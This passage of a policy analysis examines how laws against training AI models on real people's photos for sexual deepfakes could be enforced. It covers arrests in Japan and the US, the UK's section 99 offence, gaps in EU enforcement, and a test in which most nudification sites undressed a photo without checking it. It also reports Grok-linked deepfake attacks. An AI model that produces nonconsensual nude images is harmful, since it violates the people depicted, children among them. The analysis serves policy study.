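The clearest example of police encountering models trained at home is a case from Sapporo. In January 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 31-year-old man there who had allegedly used pictures of actresses and pop idols to train free image software on his home computer, according to The Star's *Man in Sapporo held on suspicion of creating sexual deepfakes* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Tokyo police arrest man over sexual deepfakes of celebrities* reports that the training covered about 300 women and that the computer contained some 520,000 fake images. He allegedly advertised on social media, had about 80 subscribers and sometimes let high-paying clients choose the celebrity. Jiji Press's *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* (2026) puts his sales at about 11 million yen, or more than $70,000.

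The police had evidence of the training, the targets and the purpose, but they arrested him on suspicion of posting 14 images. Other cases were also based on images rather than on training a model.

| Case | How the suspect allegedly made the images | What the authorities acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2024 | With Stable Diffusion, from written prompts | Producing, distributing and possessing images of children |
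| Akita, Japan, 2025 | With generative AI | Displaying sexual images of celebrities |
| Sapporo, Japan, 2026 | With software trained on about 300 women | Posting 14 images |
| Himeji, Japan, 2026 | With generative AI, from photographs of athletes | Creating nude images and posting them |
| Columbus, Ohio | With AI | Cyberstalking and obscene images |
| Washington, 2026 | With an app that altered photographs | Possessing images of children |

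The Japan Times describes the Akita arrest as Japan's first police action over AI-made sexual images of celebrities. The suspect allegedly made about 20,000 images of 262 women, but earned only 1.2 million yen from them in a year. According to Tokyo Weekender, Japan has no law specifically covering such images, so the police have to rely on other offences.

In the Wisconsin case, the US Department of Justice alleged that a man had generated thousands of images of children and sent some to a minor. The department says the Columbus man pleaded guilty after harassing at least six women. He sent them real and AI-generated nudes of themselves and sent a fake pornographic video of one woman to her co-workers. In Washington, federal prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old altered hundreds of photographs. Tech Times' *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026)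 reports that investigators recovered the altered images from his phone.

These cases are not a representative sample. Police announce arrests that they expect to interest the public, and someone who sells images or sends them to a victim is much easier to catch than someone who does neither. The cases therefore don't show how many people train models in private.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. One company later settled for $100,000 and accepted a ban on running such sites. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Both actions target a company or website that investigators can find, and neither requires proof that anyone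 trained a model of one person.

No prosecution under section 99 seems to have become public by early December 2026, which is not surprising after five months. The Home Office published its advice to police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, and a case over an adapter would require officers to examine a type of file that most have never seen. UK law gives investigators some help by providing a defence for people who make or supply a generator to investigate crime, and by covering acts that British nationals and companies commit abroad. Foreign operators based abroad will be harder to prosecute.

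### Who would enforce a European rule

The AI Act requires every EU member state to name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and one market surveillance authority (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The market surveillance authority would handle most national enforcement of the nudification ban. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points still had no entry for Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria or Croatia.

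In late November, days before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained about enforcement in Belgium, Austria and Croatia. The Brussels Times reports that Belgium has chosen its telecommunications regulator, the BIPT, as the likely central authority and has set aside money for the work. But the Belgian parliament has yet to approve the necessary law or set a date for the vote. Belgium's digital minister attributes the delay to the country's plan to share enforcement among several authorities, each of which must be formally appointed.

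People in these countries can still go to court directly, or use the complaint tool that the European Commission's AI Office runs for the systems it supervises. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law on digital services to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. The Commission can question a few large companies this way, but it can't question everyone who owns a graphics card.

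Even websites that advertise openly have been hard to supervise. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and warnings about consent. When ten sites were tested with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person, none rejected the picture for its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

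The test doesn't prove that the sites would accept a real woman's photograph, because the investigators avoided using one without consent. Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to information on how the sites process photographs, or a legal way to test the sites with donated pictures. Private training would be harder for a regulator to investigate because there is no public service to test.

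### Would a training offence prevent harm?

Police would have hardly any time to intervene when someone trains a model at home, because training takes minutes and the first pictures can follow straight away. This weakens the argument that a training offence would let police act before anyone makes or publishes a forgery. A hosted service could stop the job before it starts, but a duty on the service to check consent would achieve that without a criminal offence covering every customer.

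Intervening early makes more sense if the aim is to prevent later images. If all 520,000 fakes on the Sapporo suspect's computer had come from his models of about 300 women, that would average about 1,700 per woman. Police who seized each model after its first hundred pictures could have prevented most of the rest. But they would still have needed to find the models, and a possession offence would also have let them seize them.

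Deterrence depends heavily on the risk of being caught. If police found one private trainer in a thousand and courts gave each of them the three-year maximum under section 99, the expected sentence would be

(1 / 1,000) × 3 × 365 ≈ 1.1 days

This detection rate is invented, and people don't calculate their risks so exactly. Some would obey because they took the ban as a sign that the practice was wrong. Others might be deterred by even a small risk of being caught, since a sentence of at least 12 months under section 99 can also place someone on the sex offenders' register. But a person who already ignores the offence of creating intimate images seems unlikely to stop because the training that precedes it has become illegal too.

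A ban would probably have more effect on people who train models for money or reputation. They need customers or an audience, so they cannot hide completely, and many could lose accounts and income. Civitai cited new laws and pressure from payment companies when it removed models of real people. This suggests that legal risk can change what visible businesses offer, though a ban on supply would also have forced Civitai to respond.

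The strongest practical argument for regulating the model is that it would give courts and hosting sites a clear reason to remove the file. At present, a rule about images may not cover an adapter, and a site may hesitate to delete a file that no law specifically prohibits. Data protection law can fill part of this gap in Europe. Elsewhere, lawmakers could provide for removal without prohibiting training, either by regulating the supply of models or by letting courts order their destruction.

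### The cost to lawful users

A consent requirement would be easy to meet for someone making portraits of herself, but harder for relatives who want to preserve the voice of a patient who can no longer speak, or for an artist working from old publicity photographs. Requiring prosecutors to disprove consent would be fairer than requiring defendants to prove it, because defendants' burden would force people to keep records for harmless private projects. It would still be workable, since prosecutors could generally call the person depicted as a witness.

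Free expression is a more serious difficulty because exceptions for parody and news are hard to apply before anyone has made a finished work, as with the satirist's adapter under the NO FAKES bill. At the training stage, a court may have only a folder of photographs and the developer's account of what they plan to do. A rule limited to sexual purposes avoids much of this problem, which helps explain why section 99 is narrower than a general ban on person-specific models.

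To find private training before anyone misused the result, the authorities would have to monitor people's computers. If software checked 10 million computers for training on one person's photographs and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. Officers could resolve many of them only by looking through private albums. Even correct flags would include people who had trained on pictures of themselves. Lawmakers can avoid home monitoring by enforcing the rule only when training is discovered later, but they would then have to accept that most private training will go undetected.

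### Switching to methods without training

If training were banned, people could switch to tools that need only one photograph, which are already popular. Mantzarlis cites figures showing that the ten nudification sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026 alone, including 6.3 million from the EU. By comparison, the "Celebrity" models on Civitai had about 15 million downloads in just over two years. Neither figure counts finished images, so they don't show which method causes more harm, but a large market for forged nudes clearly exists without person-specific models. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that most of those attacks had links to Grok, which also needs no training on the target.

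None of this measures how many people would switch after a ban. People who imitate someone's writing, or who want a long, consistent series of pictures, would have the most reason to keep training.

Switching could even make enforcement easier in some cases, because a person who stops training at home and uses a website creates records with its operator and perhaps with a payment company. The site also depends on larger businesses. Mantzarlis found that the nudification sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them had advertised on Meta. But at least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they identified as Qwen, which has open weights, and someone with enough technical skill could run such a model at home instead. Police who later searched that computer would find no adapter or training photographs, and perhaps only a single portrait that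 anyone might have saved.
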